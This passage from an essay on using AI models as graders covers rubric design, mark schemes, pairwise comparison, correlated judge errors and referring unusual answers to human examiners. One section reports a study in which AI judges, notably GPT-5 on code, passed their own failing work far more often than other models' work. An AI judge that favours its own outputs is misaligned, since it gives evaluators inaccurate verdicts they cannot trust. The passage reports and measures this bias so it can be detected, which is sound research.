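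The physicians' own standard is also open to question. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (2026) is about the cases where they disagree, and Mutisya and colleagues (2025) question the kind of medical evidence behind the benchmark. If a criterion reflects the habits of the physician who wrote it, an equally sound treatment from another tradition could lose marks even when the judge applies the criterion perfectly.

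Adding more judges may not reveal such problems. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) looked at 92 HealthBench verdicts where a cheaper type of model had disagreed with the reference label. Three AI judges gave the same supposedly wrong verdict 55.8% of the time, compared with the 27.5% expected if their errors were independent. Either the models share a weakness or some of the labels are wrong, and a vote among the models can't show which.

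### High marks for failed work

A judge can also pass work that an expert would fail, even when it has good criteria and the right answer. In another study from Nagl's review, Karp and colleagues tested this on a Polish exam for the board that hears appeals about public contracts. The judge had the examining committee's criteria and the correct legal analysis. It scored three model-written judgments between 85 and 90 out of 100. The committee had scored them between 8 and 37 and failed all three for fundamental errors.

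The judge had the answer here, so not having it can't be the cause. One possible explanation is the way points add up. If a fundamental error loses only the 10 points for one criterion, a judgment that meets every other criterion still scores 90, whereas an examiner may decide that the error makes the whole judgment useless. A rule that such errors override the total might help, but Nagl notes that the study did not test one.

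### Judges that favour their own models

AI judges often prefer their own writing, and clear criteria do not prevent this. In *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026) had 12 models judge their own and one another's work against yes-or-no criteria. Some criteria came from a benchmark of instructions that a program can check, such as "no commas". Others asked whether a piece of code would pass a particular test. The correct verdict was therefore known without human judgement.

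For each judge, they calculated how often it passed its own work on criteria that the work had failed, and divided this by the same rate for unrelated models' work. A ratio of 1 means no self-preference. On code, GPT-5 had a ratio of 20, although 97% of its verdicts were correct. When the team compared only answers of similar difficulty, the ratio was still between 7 and 15 in every group except the easiest. This suggests that the bias isn't only due to GPT-5 writing better code than most models, which may make its mistakes harder to spot. The bias was much weaker on the simple instructions, where only two judges had ratios clearly above 1.

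On HealthBench, GPT-5 gave its own answers a bonus of between 4 and 5 points out of 100, and the small model Gemma 3 4B gave its own almost 11. The two Llama judges were, if anything, stricter with their own answers than with other models'. The bias was stronger on criteria about communication and emergency referrals than on those about accuracy. These figures compare each judge with a majority vote of five judges rather than with physicians.

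Lin found no such preference. GPT-5.6 Luna gave its own answers an average of 0.874 and Claude Sonnet 5's answers 0.886, while Sonnet 5 gave Luna's answers 0.861 and its own 0.864. Most of Lin's questions came with an official answer, which may have left less room for subjective judgment, but this is a guess, since Lin tested only two model families.

If AI judges prefer their own work because it is familiar, they might also mark down valid answers in an unfamiliar style, whoever wrote them. The evidence that familiarity explains the preference is mixed. *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* (2026) cites work that links the preference to familiarity as well as to model family. However, Pombal and colleagues found that it correlates more with a judge's ability to recognise its own output, and with the length of the output, than with how predictable the text is to the judge.

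Neither result shows how judges treat unfamiliar ideas. A direct test would use pairs of answers that experts had rated equally good, one conventional and one unusual, and check whether the judge scored the unusual one lower. It should vary style and ideas separately, because a judge might accept unusual prose but still mark down an unusual argument.

### Comparing answers in pairs

The main alternative to scoring with criteria is to show the judge two answers at a time, ask which is better, and build a ranking from many such comparisons. This can help with unexpected answers because the judge can reward a quality nobody thought to list, such as an elegant way of protecting the client, which a rubric may not cover.

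JudgmentBench tested whether lawyers judge legal work better by comparing versions or by scoring them against a rubric. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote three versions of each piece of work, using prompts designed to produce three levels of quality. The lawyers then made 1,530 comparisons and gave 1,539 rubric scores. The rubrics awarded points for structure, style and substance, and deducted them for faults such as invented material. Comparison recovered the intended order with an average rank correlation of 0.908, while rubric scoring reached 0.150. Comparison also took less than half the time. The gap was smaller when GPT-5.4 was the judge, with correlations of 0.38 for comparison and 0.20 for rubric scoring, according to Nagl's summary.

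The difference between the methods is smaller for single judgments, where comparisons matched the intended order 66.9% of the time and rubric scores matched it 54.2% of the time. Pooling about 50 comparisons per task can turn a modest advantage into a nearly perfect order. The correlation is also a coarse measure with only three versions to rank, because swapping two neighbours lowers it from 1 to 0.5. Still, there were just as many rubric scores to pool, and their correlation with the intended order stayed close to zero. The rubrics may not have listed what separated the versions.

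Nagl also objects that the prompts made every aspect of an answer better or worse together, which favours grading by overall impression. Real answers differ more in which issues they discuss, and rubrics are designed to record that. Nagl adds that nobody had checked the rubrics against graded answers, so the experiment may show only that these particular rubrics were weak.

Comparison also can't decide by itself whether an answer is right. If "beech" and "elm" are both correct, a judge that has to choose between them will reject a correct answer unless it can declare a tie. A wrong answer wins when both are wrong, as with "pine" and "plastic". An exam or benchmark that needs a pass mark has to compare each answer with something fixed, such as an answer that experts consider a bare pass. A valid answer that takes an unusual route could then pass without resembling the bare pass, if the judge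 could tell it was at least as good. Nagl says that comparisons of this kind, with a reason for each criterion, are untested.

Two other results weaken the case for comparing answers in pairs. Pombal's team found that self-preference was much stronger when judges compared pairs than when they applied yes-or-no criteria, perhaps because a judge recognises its own answer more easily next to someone else's. In Cope's study, using the professor's rubric to compare pairs worked no better than using it to score each answer separately. Comparison therefore seems most useful for ranking open-ended work, or for finding good answers that a rubric has scored too low.

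### How often valid answers fail

Few of these experiments count false rejections separately. Jain's does, and most of its judges rejected few valid comments. The unanimous zeros at Durham show that judges without a solution sometimes reject good answers. Al Zubaer's team tested task-specific schemes without a sample solution, but reported overall agreement with the human grades, which does not show how many good answers lost marks.

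Jain's rates also combine ordinary and unusual answers. Even when the criteria don't specify an expected answer, the judge can find an answer unusual. If such answers are rare, the judge could reject all of them and still have a low overall rate, just as it could still have high agreement.

To find out, an auditor can ask the human graders to mark which correct answers surprised them, then calculate how often the judge rejects those answers. A random sample will usually contain too few of them. Even if the judge accepted all 30 surprising answers in a sample, its true rejection rate for such answers could be almost 10%. A more efficient method is to ask experts to write valid answers that take uncommon routes, then have the judge grade them with the criteria alone, with a reference alone and with both. Like other probes, this test also needs wrong answers, which should look equally unusual.

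## Writing a scoring guide that covers answers no one foresaw

Examiners who write marking criteria also decide, often without noticing, how unexpected answers will be treated. Pollitt and colleagues surveyed GCSE papers and ranked the marking guides by how much each one helps a marker with real answers. For questions that need between a phrase and a few sentences, the ranking has four main levels, from least to most helpful.

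| Type of guide | Example from a GCSE paper |
|---|---|
| Model answer | A quality circle is a group of employees who look for quality problems, work out solutions and recommend them (1 mark) |
| List of good answers | Reasons for using an ingredient in a filling: binding, texture, flavour, colour and several more |
| List of good and poor answers | To make a handle more comfortable: a mark for rounding off the edges, no mark for padding, fabric, foam or rubber |
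| Rule that separates good from poor | A renewable source of energy is one that "doesn't run out" |

The model answer has three parts but is worth one mark, so a marker can't tell how much of it a candidate must give to earn the mark. A list of acceptable answers works when it is complete. For example, one question asks which direction a camera was pointing. The guide lists south, south-west, south-south-west and their abbreviations, and it is hard to think of another acceptable answer.

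Adding poor answers to the guide helps with near misses, but the list can be puzzling without reasons. For example, a marker may not see why a rubber grip is listed as a poor answer when it would seem to make a handle more comfortable. Perhaps the examiner wanted a change of shape rather than an added material. If so, a rule saying this would also help the marker score answers such as cork or leather, and the question should have asked for a change of shape.

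An unforeseen answer is on neither list, so a marker can judge it only by the rule. For example, the answer "you can use as much wind as you like and there will still be wind tomorrow" uses none of the guide's words, but a marker can compare its idea with "doesn't run out".

Many guides end their lists with "any other relevant answer". Pollitt's group objects that this phrase doesn't help markers decide whether an unexpected answer is relevant enough. Suppose candidates explain why an ingredient is used in a filling by writing "it stops the filling going off" and "it is cheap". Neither reason is on the list, but both are relevant in some sense. A rule such as "says what the ingredient does to the taste, texture, look, nutrition or shelf life of the filling" accepts the first and rejects the second. An examiner who wants to allow cost can add it. The vague phrase permits an AI judge to accept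 alternatives but gives it no standard for doing so, and the Durham experiment showed that permission alone is not enough.

A rule doesn't supply knowledge, however, so a good one often needs a reference list or evidence beside it.

### Longer answers

For essays, the highest-ranked guides have a scale that describes what "better" means on that task. One geography guide, on cliff erosion, goes from description to incomplete explanation to complete explanation with a case study. Putting a model essay at the top of the scale can be harmful, because it may be so good that markers rarely give real candidates the highest level.

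Counting points can fail even when the examiner foresaw every point. A four-mark question asks how glaciers wear away the land, and its guide lists nine points worth one mark each. The answer "Gravity makes the glacier move slowly, and over time it smoothes the surface" earns all four marks without mentioning that rocks in the ice scrape the ground, which is the mechanism. Counting points gives too little credit in a question about bicycle frames, where "lighter, so faster" and "stronger, so it can take greater forces" would earn two marks each. A candidate who combines the two ideas by citing a good strength-to-weight ratio gets only two marks, although the answer is more sophisticated. A rule can prevent both errors by stating which ideas are essential and crediting them whether they come separately or together.

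### One question, rewritten

Pollitt's group found the question "What does deforestation mean?" in three exam papers from two boards, each with a different scoring guide. The table includes a list of poor answers, invented to complete the ranking, and shows how each guide scores two other invented answers.

| Guide | "Flooding a whole forest to make a reservoir" | "Chopping down the tree in your garden" |
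|---|---|---|
| "Removal of trees" (1 mark) | Marker must decide whether flooding is removal | Marker must decide whether one tree is enough |
| "Removal of trees, cut down, burning, destroyed" (1 mark) | Probably passes as "destroyed" | Probably passes as "cut down" |
| The same list, with "do not accept a single tree" (1 mark) | Probably passes | Fails |
| 1 mark for an incomplete definition, 2 for a full one, which "needs some reference to scale" | 2 marks | 1 mark |

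With the last guide, a judge can decide how to score the two answers and also distinguish candidates who understand half the idea from those who understand all of it.

The scoring guide's example of a full definition mentions "cutting down or burning trees", so a strict AI judge might still conclude that flooding doesn't count. A safer version would read: "Give one mark if the answer says that trees are removed or destroyed, by any means. Give a second if it makes clear that this happens to an area of forest, not just to individual trees. Wording does not matter." The examiner would also have to decide whether cutting down a forest and replanting it counts, since many foresters would not call that deforestation.

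### What flexibility costs in consistency

Matching an answer to a list takes less judgement than applying a rule, so one would expect markers to agree more when they have a list. *Mark scheme features associated with different levels of marker agreement* (Bramley, 2009) provides the largest set of figures on agreement, drawn from over 114,000 answers in 38 exams. An examiner had marked each answer, and a team leader had then marked it again. On a typical one-mark question, the two marks were identical about 99% of the time. Agreement was lower on questions worth more marks, and it also varied with features of the guide.

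| Feature of the guide | Agreement compared with similar questions |
|---|---|
| More acceptable points than marks | About 4 percentage points lower on one- and two-mark questions, and lower still on larger ones |
| Notes on variants or conditions | Mostly 2 to 3 points higher where markers look for creditable points, slightly lower where there is a single fixed answer |
| Wrong answers listed | Lower on fixed-answer questions and on small points-based ones |
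| Quality levels instead of points | Slightly lower at 4 marks, equal at 5 to 9, higher from 10 marks up |

These are associations, and some probably have little to do with the guide. Examiners have most reason to list wrong answers when candidates come close to the right one, and those near misses are hard to mark whether or not the guide lists them. The high-mark questions with quality levels also came from only a few subjects.

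More importantly, agreement is the wrong measure here, because two markers who both reject a valid answer such as "elm" agree perfectly. Bramley similarly warns that when several answers are valid, a guide that accepts only one may raise agreement while making the question a worse test. Some loss of agreement is therefore reasonable if the guide accepts more valid answers.

AlphaPlus's *Standardisation methods, mark schemes, and their impact on marking reliability* (2014), a review for the English exam regulator Ofqual, found little detailed research on scoring guides and few clear conclusions. One study it covered tested nine features of guides with quality levels, including the number of levels and the presence of instructions, and none had a statistically significant effect on accuracy. The most consistent advice across the literature was to keep guides clear and simple. The guides for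 one English test for fourteen-year-olds contained assessment objectives, sample content, performance criteria and example answers. Markers mostly used the performance criteria and remained unsure about key issues because the other material obscured the principle behind the marking.

The review also describes a 2011 study by Black, Suto and Bramley, in which examiners marked unusual answers less accurately than typical ones. AlphaPlus connects this with a 2011 article in which Ahmed and Pollitt developed their ranking further and argued that the better types should make marking more consistent. But the study does not show that the better types solve the problem with unusual answers. To test that, researchers would have to give markers the same unusual answers with a list and with a rule.

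It is unclear how much of this applies to AI judges. Bramley suggests that human markers who scan for the usual answer may overlook a variant that the guide accepts, and a model should be less prone to that mistake. Keeping the guide simple may still matter, since Nagl cites a study in which agreement fell after a language model elaborated on criteria that people had written.

### Grids and halo effects

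Many rubrics are grids with the same number of levels for every criterion. In *Common Structural Design Features of Rubrics May Represent a Threat to Validity*, Humphry and Heldsinger (2014) studied one such rubric, with which about 200 raters a year scored stories by some 87,000 pupils in Western Australia. It had nine criteria, most scored from 0 to 7. The totals clustered around 9, 18 and 27 because raters tended to give a story the same score on every criterion. About 55% of the pupils got the same score on at least seven of the nine.

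The researchers tested whether the pattern came from a halo effect, the usual explanation, in which a rater's overall impression of a piece influences every separate score. They had nine raters score each story, each on a different criterion and without knowing the others' scores. The pattern persisted, and removing overlap between the descriptions of different criteria reduced it only modestly.

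The team then wrote a new rubric by comparing about 100 real stories and giving each criterion as many levels as they could tell apart, such as three for paragraphing and seven for vocabulary. The three clusters had appeared in five successive years under the old rubric, but in none of the three years under the new one.

The new rubric also had some different criteria, so the grid may not have been the only cause. Uneven levels would probably make the clusters somewhat less distinct even if raters still went by their overall impression. AlphaPlus reports that a grid layout made no significant difference to accuracy, but the two findings are compatible because raters will still agree if a rubric pushes them all towards the same uniform scores.

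Uniform scores across criteria are a risk for unusual answers. A story with original ideas and an odd structure, for example, needs a high score on one criterion and a low one on another. Developers often run an AI judge separately on each criterion to keep the scores independent, but the test with nine raters suggests this may not help if the rubric causes the uniform scores. A team can check by comparing how often the judge gives near-identical scores across all the criteria with how often human experts do.

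### Drafting, trying out and fixing the guide

Pollitt's group recommends writing the scoring guide before the question, which reverses the usual order. The examiner starts with the idea of the task, describes the answers that would show the skill, writes the guide, and finally words the question. Someone with an existing set of questions can't do all of this but can still follow most of the procedure below.

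1. **State the principle of credit.** One or two sentences should say what an answer has to show. If the people writing the guide can't agree on them, the markers are unlikely to agree on the answers.
2. **Predict good and poor answers.** Pollitt's group imagines an anxious borderline candidate reading the question, thinking of something and writing it down. Asked about deforestation, this candidate might misread the question and describe its effects, remember only the Amazon, or give an example instead of a definition. The guide needs a decision on each.
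3. **Mark real answers with the draft.** At least two experts and the AI judge should mark the same answers independently. They should record every answer that the guide failed to settle, even if they happened to give it the same mark.
4. **Revise the rule before the lists.** Adding "flooding" to a list settles one answer, while adding "by any means" to the rule settles a whole group.
5. **Try the revised guide on fresh answers, then fix it.** The final version gets a number, and every answer is marked with it. (Changing a guide once grading has begun is a matter for the next section.)

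Even if a trial on 60 fresh answers reveals no gap, the guide could still fail on up to about 5% of answers. If unexpected answers keep appearing and the rule doesn't settle them, Pollitt's group suspects that the problem lies in the question itself or in the examiner's prediction of how candidates would respond.

Few real answers are unusual, but a language model can write more unusual ones. A sensible method is to have several models answer the question without seeing the guide, then show them the answers collected so far and ask for correct answers with a different method, assumption or conclusion. Without the second request, the models may repeat the most common answer. For each unusual answer, the models should also write a wrong one that looks equally unusual.

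For the toy question, this might produce balsa and yew. Balsa is soft, but it is a hardwood because it comes from a broad-leaved tree. Yew is hard, but it is a softwood because it comes from a conifer. A judge that classifies wood by how hard it is will get both wrong.

An expert has to check these answers, since a model can make an invalid one sound convincing. It is also better not to rely on the judging model for them, because it may produce only alternatives it already recognises. When a model drafts the scoring guide, Nagl recommends marking the source of each criterion, such as the task, the sample solution or the model's own assumptions, so that the examiner knows what to confirm.

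### Crediting the argument rather than the result

On many legal questions, two candidates can reach opposite conclusions and both deserve credit. German law lets candidates challenge their grades in court when an exam controls entry to a profession, because such exams restrict the freedom to choose an occupation. As Nagl explains, two 1991 decisions of the Federal Constitutional Court give candidates an "answer latitude", which means that an examiner may not mark a defensible, well-argued solution wrong. Courts fully review whether an examiner has broken this rule, but they give examiners much more freedom to judge how persuasive or well structured an answer is.

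A guide can follow this rule by giving points for arguments. Take the pigeon-feeding ban that was missing from the council's agenda. If the guide gives four points for concluding that the ban is invalid, a candidate who guesses correctly gets all four, while one who argues well for the opposite view gets none. The examiner could instead give points for stating the rule about agendas, applying it to the facts and weighing the arguments about the consequences. A well-argued answer then earns points whichever conclusion it reaches, and a guess earns few.

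This approach suits questions with more than one defensible conclusion. If the law clearly settles the matter, or the question is a calculation, the correct result can deserve its own credit.

Guides for law exams sometimes also reserve a pool of points for the marker's overall impression. Nagl advises against an unrestricted pool because nobody can check how the marker used it. A small pool, perhaps a tenth of the points, is easier to defend if the marker can use it only for sound solutions the guide did not foresee and must give a written reason.

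### Charging for a mistake once

German courts also limit deductions for follow-on errors. In *Neubewertung einer Klausur in der Ersten Juristischen Staatsprüfung* (2021), a judgment about a civil-law paper in a state law exam, the Würzburg administrative court (VG Würzburg) held that a follow-on error may not count against the candidate more than once. According to Nagl, the examiner otherwise decides how much weight the error carries.

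The same problem arises in a much simpler GCSE question from Pollitt's survey. It asks for the weekly wage bill for eight mechanics who each work 40 hours at £11 an hour. The guide gives one mark for 440 × 8 and one for 3520. A candidate who works out the total hours first and writes "320 × 11 = 3520" has used an equally good method, but a literal judge would give only the second mark.

Pollitt's group then considers a candidate who gets the total hours wrong and writes "340 × 11 = 3740". Neither line of the guide appears in this answer, so a literal judge gives it zero. A better guide gives one mark for multiplying the number of mechanics, the hours and the hourly pay in any order, and one for the correct total. The candidate then gets one mark out of two, because the multiplication is correct but the wrong hours make the total wrong.

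The guide has to specify which marks a slip can affect. If the second mark were for any total that follows from the candidate's own figures, this candidate would get full marks for a wrong wage bill. But suppose the question offered a third mark for adding £500 for rent. The candidate should earn that mark for a total of £4,240, which follows correctly from £3,740, but not for £4,340, which contains a new mistake.

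The judge must also work out where 340 came from, since the candidate didn't write "8 × 40". The guide could allow credit when the rest of the calculation makes the method clear, and have the judge flag the answer when it doesn't. This is harder than checking one number, and AlphaPlus reports that human markers were less accurate on mathematics questions with a follow-on rule. A program can help by recalculating the later steps with the candidate's figures. Nagl also recommends having a program add up the marks, because language models make mistakes in sums.

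### When one step removes another

Sometimes a valid answer skips part of the expected solution. In an example from Nagl, step A is worth 4 points, and the answer to it determines whether the candidate reaches step B, which is worth 6. Suppose two candidates do equally well on A. One answers yes and goes on to B. The other gives a defensible argument for no, so B doesn't arise.

| Candidate | Step A | Step B | Score out of 10 | Score out of the steps reached |
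|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goes on to B | 3 of 4 | 3 of 6 | 60% | 60% |
| Stops after A | 3 of 4 | Does not arise | 30% | 75% |

If the total is 10, the second candidate is penalized for reaching a permissible conclusion, because even a perfect argument gets at most 40%. Rescaling the total to 4 unfairly favors the second candidate instead, since a perfect but much shorter answer gets 100%, while the candidate who took on the extra work in B could lose marks there.

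The examiner therefore has to give the shorter path comparable opportunities to earn points, not just mark B "not applicable". For example, the guide could give a candidate who stops at A up to six points for answering the strongest arguments on the other side and explaining what follows from the negative answer. These steps need to take about as much skill as B, but they can be shorter. The examiner could also ask every candidate for an auxiliary opinion, a standard part of German legal exams, which discusses B in case the answer to A is wrong, so that everyone has the same 10 points available.

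The guide also has to cover a candidate who denies A without a defensible reason. The examiner decides how many marks to deduct for that mistake. The judge then grades what follows against the candidate's own decision and counts any new mistake inside B separately. If the candidate denies A but continues as if the answer were yes, the judge should flag the contradiction rather than choose the path with the higher score. For this to work, the judge must record each missing step and why it is missing.

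### A sample guide for an AI judge

The invented guide below is for a three-mark version of the toy question: "Name a hardwood that would suit a child's toy. Give one property of the wood and explain how it makes the wood suitable."

| Text for the judge | Why it is there |
|---|---|
| "Credit knowledge of hardwoods and the ability to link a property of a wood to what a toy needs." | This is the principle of credit. The judge returns to it when the examples don't help. |
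| "Mark 1: names a hardwood, meaning timber from a broad-leaved tree, however hard or soft it is." | The definition settles balsa and yew. |
| "Examples: beech, maple, cherry, elm, balsa. The list is incomplete. Do not reject a wood because it is missing." | The examples show the standard without becoming the only permitted answers. |
| "Do not accept pine or yew (conifers) or MDF (a manufactured board)." | The reasons let the judge deal with similar answers, such as spruce or chipboard. |
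| "Mark 2: gives a property that the named wood has." | The judge checks the property against the candidate's wood, not against beech. |
| "Mark 3: explains how this property helps the person who uses or makes the toy." | The criterion accepts any sound explanation. |
| "Decide each mark separately. If the wood is wrong, judge marks 2 and 3 by the wood the candidate named." | A mistake in the first step costs one mark, and the judge has less reason to score everything alike. |
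| "Accept any wording, order or spelling that leaves the meaning clear." | The question tests knowledge of wood, not expression. |
| "Use the attached timber list to check facts. If it does not settle the point and you are not sure, answer 'uncertain'." | A gap in the evidence doesn't become a rejection. |
| "For each mark, answer 'met', 'not met' or 'uncertain', quote the candidate's words if there are any, and give a reason. Do not add up the marks." | A program can check that the quotation is genuine and do the sum, and a person can review the uncertain cases. |

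Four invented answers show how the guide should work.

| Answer | Wood | Property | Explanation | Marks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Maple. It is hard, so it doesn't dent when a child drops it." | Met | Met | Met | 3 |
| "Balsa. It is light, so a toy glider stays up longer." | Met | Met | Met | 3 |
| "Pine. It is light, so a toddler can lift the toy." | Not met | Met | Met | 2 |
| "Birch. It is hard because it is a hardwood." | Met | Met | Not met | 2 |

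The guide doesn't settle how to mark a fifth answer, "Beech. It is safe, so children can play with it". "Safe" might count as a property, or it might just repeat that the wood is suitable. The stricter reading fits the principle of credit better, because the answer doesn't show that the candidate knows anything about beech beyond its name. The examiner could add to the second criterion that a property must be one of the timber itself, such as its grain, weight or lack of toxins, and then try the guide again on new answers.

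## Handling an answer that fits nothing in the guide

Even a guide that examiners have tried out won't settle how to mark some answers. Suppose a candidate answers the toy question with "Birch plywood. It has crossed layers, so the toy won't warp." Birch is a broad-leaved tree, so the sample guide's definition of a hardwood seems to cover it. But the guide also excludes MDF for being a manufactured board, and plywood is one too. The judge has to follow one line and ignore the other, and its verdict may look as certain as any other. Someone has to notice the conflict, resolve it, and apply the decision to every other candidate who wrote about plywood.

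### Signs of an unforeseen answer

The judge can report most of the signs itself if its form has a place for them.

| Sign | Example from the toy question | How to catch it |
|---|---|---|
| No match with a reference or listed example | "Rubberwood", a hardwood that the guide doesn't list | The judge records which example the answer matches, if any |
| A criterion that doesn't fit | "Oak lasts for decades, so we cut down fewer trees" helps neither the child nor the maker | The judge may report a sound point that no criterion covers |
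| Lines of the guide that conflict | Birch plywood | The judge cites every line that bears on its verdict |
| Judges that disagree | One accepts plywood and another rejects it | A program compares verdicts on each criterion, since equal totals can hide a disagreement |
| Silent evidence | The timber list has no entry for rubberwood | The judge records "no entry" separately from "contradicted" |

A judge can usually accept an answer that matches the guide, but it should look further before rejecting one that doesn't. On the 624 answers that Feng and colleagues used for development, a judge given only the references wrongly accepted 5 and wrongly rejected 66, mostly because the references were incomplete. Gupta and Joshi describe an audit of 226,000 rejected responses in which 38.5% were correct, most often with an unexpected language, format or notation. An equivalence check can clear most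 of these correct answers without human review.

None of the signs shows that an answer is right. In another study that Gupta and Joshi review, most of the answers that AI judges disagreed on were wrong. A rule that passed every disputed answer would have accepted many wrong ones.

Existing detectors of unusual answers are of limited help. *Best Practices for Constructed-Response Scoring* (2021) describes those that ETS, an American testing organisation, uses in automated scoring. They flag responses that are blank, very short, in the wrong language or off topic. These are all poor answers, and a detector of this kind would let "elm" through to a judge whose guide lists only "beech".

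That judge might then reject elm without flagging any doubt, so people also need to grade a random sample of the unflagged rejections. ETS likewise advises having people rate a sample when a machine does all the scoring.

### When the judge cannot decide

It is a mistake for a scoring program to turn "cannot judge" into a zero or to leave the answer out. In Feng's development data, 79 to 89% of the answers labelled "cannot judge" were correct. The questions were short and factual, so the share could be quite different for essays. But a judge probably hesitates less over a plainly wrong answer, so undecided answers may often be good elsewhere too.

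Suppose a model answers 60 of 100 questions correctly. The judge cannot decide on 10 of the answers, 8 of which are correct, and grades the other 90 without error, so it passes 52. The model scores 52% if undecided answers count as wrong, and 58% (52 out of 90) if they are dropped. A second model also answers 60 questions correctly, but the judge cannot decide on 20 of its answers, 16 of which are correct. This model would score 44% or 55%. Both methods penalise the second model for giving more unusual answers.

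Until someone has graded the undecided answers, the first model's score is between 52% and 62%, and the evaluator should report that range. If there are too many to grade, grading a random sample is enough to estimate how many are correct.

If the judge is rerun until it gives a verdict, that verdict would depend a lot on chance, because "cannot judge" was among the least repeatable outputs in Feng's tests. FactForm instead gives half credit for an unsure verdict. Its form also reduced GPT-6.1 Terra's refusals from 8–13% of answers under simpler prompts to 0.1%. Half credit is a reasonable stopgap in an average over a thousand answers, but it is much less fair to a candidate, who loses half a mark on a valid answer because the judge was unsure.

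### Why a vote among judges is not enough

The usual remedy for an unreliable judge is to add more judges and take a vote. If each is right more often than not and their errors are independent, a larger panel makes fewer mistakes. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) measured how far this holds for nine models from seven families, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. In the main test, the models decided whether one sentence implied another, contradicted it or did neither, for 1,000 pairs of sentences. A hundred people had labelled each pair, and Kohli treated the majority label as correct.

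The panel's majority was right 72.0% of the time, and the best single model 71.8%. In a simulation where each judge kept its error rates but erred independently, the majority was right about 94% of the time. On two similar sets of questions, the best model beat the panel by 6.5 and 2.5 points.

The judges tended to make the same mistakes. Kohli expresses this as the number of independent votes that would carry the same information:

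effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

Here k is the number of judges and φ is the average correlation between their errors. Nine judges with a correlation of 0.391 provide 9 / 4.13, or 2.18, effective votes. As k grows, the result approaches 1/φ, so even a hundred judges with this correlation would provide fewer than 2.6. Five provide 1.96, so there is little reason to pay for more. Using only the best model from each family lowered the number to 1.93, and asking the models to reason step by step lowered it to 1.94. By a rough estimate, ten people would provide 4.0 to 5.8 effective votes on these sets of questions.

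Agreement among the nine judges was therefore weak evidence. They were unanimous on 319 pairs and wrong on 29 of those (9.1%). Independent judges would almost never have been unanimously wrong. People often disagreed about these pairs too, so some of the supposed errors may be defensible readings. But on the 179 pairs where at least 80% of people agreed, the panel still had only 2.67 effective votes. Kohli tested classification and choices between two responses but not the marking of open answers, where the correlation could be higher or lower.

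A vote can also hide that a question is open. In *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners*, the Thai bar-exam study, three examiners and 26 AI judges marked the same 15 answers. On a chance-corrected measure of agreement, the examiners scored 0.36 and a panel of three leading models scored 0.77. Nearly all the difference came from the question described earlier, where the regulations didn't settle how much to deduct for omitting the section on good faith. On three answers to that question, one examiner gave 1 or 2 points while the others gave 6 to 8.

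No AI judge reproduced the minority reading. The closest was the small model GPT-5.4 Nano, which gave two of the answers 1 and 0.5 points but the third 5.5. A vote among the 26 judges would have returned the majority reading and shown almost no sign of the dispute. Choosing more capable models wouldn't have helped, since Claude 4.6 Opus and Grok 4.1 Fast both marked close to the majority, although they scored 20 and 8 out of 30 when they took the exam. Choosing the judge that agrees best with the examiners' average would make matters worse, because it would exclude any judge that applies the minority reading.

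These are only three answers to one question, and the judges missed the harsher reading. The study therefore shows that AI judges converge on one reading, but it doesn't show that they reject valid answers. They might also miss a more generous minority reading, although that needs a separate test.

The judges' written reasons were more useful than their marks. The three leading models mentioned the missing section every time, but the marking form had no option for reporting that the regulations didn't settle the matter. A team that runs two or three judges can treat disagreement as a sign that the guide may not cover an answer, but should also search the reasons for points that no line of the guide covers. Answers on which all the judges agree should still be subject to the random checks.

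### Referring the answer to a person

Testing organisations already have ways to handle answers that an ordinary marker can't score. ETS uses examples of unusual responses to teach its raters how to score them and when to pass them to a more expert rater. In the English exams that Morin and colleagues studied, a team leader oversees about six to eight examiners, and a principal examiner sets the standard for the whole paper.

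An AI judge should refer an answer that fits nothing in the guide to someone with the authority to change the guide as well as the mark. In Morin's account, when a school in England challenged a result, reviewers changed a mark only if the original marker had misapplied the mark scheme. A marker who refused "elm" because the scheme listed only beech had applied the scheme correctly, so the review could leave the zero in place. The person who receives the AI judge's referral should also be able to judge whether the answer meets the principle of credit, and amend the guide if it does.

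How many answers to refer to people depends on the questions. If an evaluator had referred every pair on which Kohli's nine judges disagreed, people would have had to label 681 of the 1,000 pairs, though Kohli had deliberately included many contentious ones. Assuming they were always right, they would have corrected 251 of the panel's 280 errors and missed the other 29, on which the judges all agreed. On the Durham physics questions, referring a fifth of the answers would have removed more than half of the error.

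In selective grading, the judge grades only the answers it is confident about and refers the rest. The evaluator uses human labels to set the confidence threshold. Kohli mentions one such method, Trust or Escalate (Jung and colleagues, 2025), which provably guarantees a level of agreement with people. But such a guarantee applies to average agreement across all the answers the judge grades, so a judge can meet it while rejecting every valid but unexpected answer, as long as such answers are rare.

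Showing that the judge's error rate on unexpected answers is below 5% takes about 60 labelled examples of such answers, all judged correctly. If there are too few examples, a simpler precaution is to require more confidence for a rejection than for an acceptance, so that the judge refers more of its doubtful rejections for review. This adds to the workload, but mostly where false rejections occur.

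The person should grade the answer before seeing the judge's grade, for the same reason that graders in an audit work independently. Nagl lists as an open problem whether examiners would correct a model's confident but wrong proposals. EU data protection law also gives people a right, with some exceptions, not to be subject to significant decisions based solely on automated processing, and Nagl warns that an examiner who simply adopts a model's grade risks making such a decision. German constitutional law allows a second examiner to see the first one's grade, so hiding it is good method rather than a general legal duty.

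The examiner can first read the question, answer, guide and evidence, and record a mark with a reason. The system then shows the judge's mark and reasons, which may well include something the examiner missed. The examiner may change their own mark but has to note why. Mixing some ordinary answers into the queue stops the examiner from assuming that every answer in it is odd.

The examiner's mark should then replace the judge's rather than be averaged with it. In one of ETS's worked examples, a response gets a second human rating if the human and automated scores differ by more than a point, and the final score is the average of all three. Averaging is sensible when raters differ by chance, but not when the judge rejects a valid answer because nobody foresaw it. If two people give such an answer the full three points and the judge gives it zero, the average is two, and the candidate loses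 a point.

Some referrals only require one person to look up a fact, such as whether rubberwood comes from a broad-leaved tree (it does). If the question is whether a view is defensible, at least two experts should decide separately. If they disagree because both readings are sound, the German rule on answer latitude supports giving credit.

### Amending the guide and regrading

A ruling on one answer is unfair to other candidates until it is added to the guide. Suppose the principal examiner decides that "birch plywood" earns the first mark because the candidate has named a hardwood. The examiner drafts a new line, "Accept a manufactured board if the answer names the hardwood in it". Before adopting it, the examiner tries it on similar answers and finds that "oak-veneered MDF" would pass, although only the thin surface is oak. Changing "the hardwood in it" to "the hardwood that makes up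 most of it" excludes that answer.

The record of the change can be short.

| Entry | Content |
|---|---|
| Answer | "Birch plywood" |
| Problem | The definition of a hardwood accepts it, and the reason for excluding MDF rejects it |
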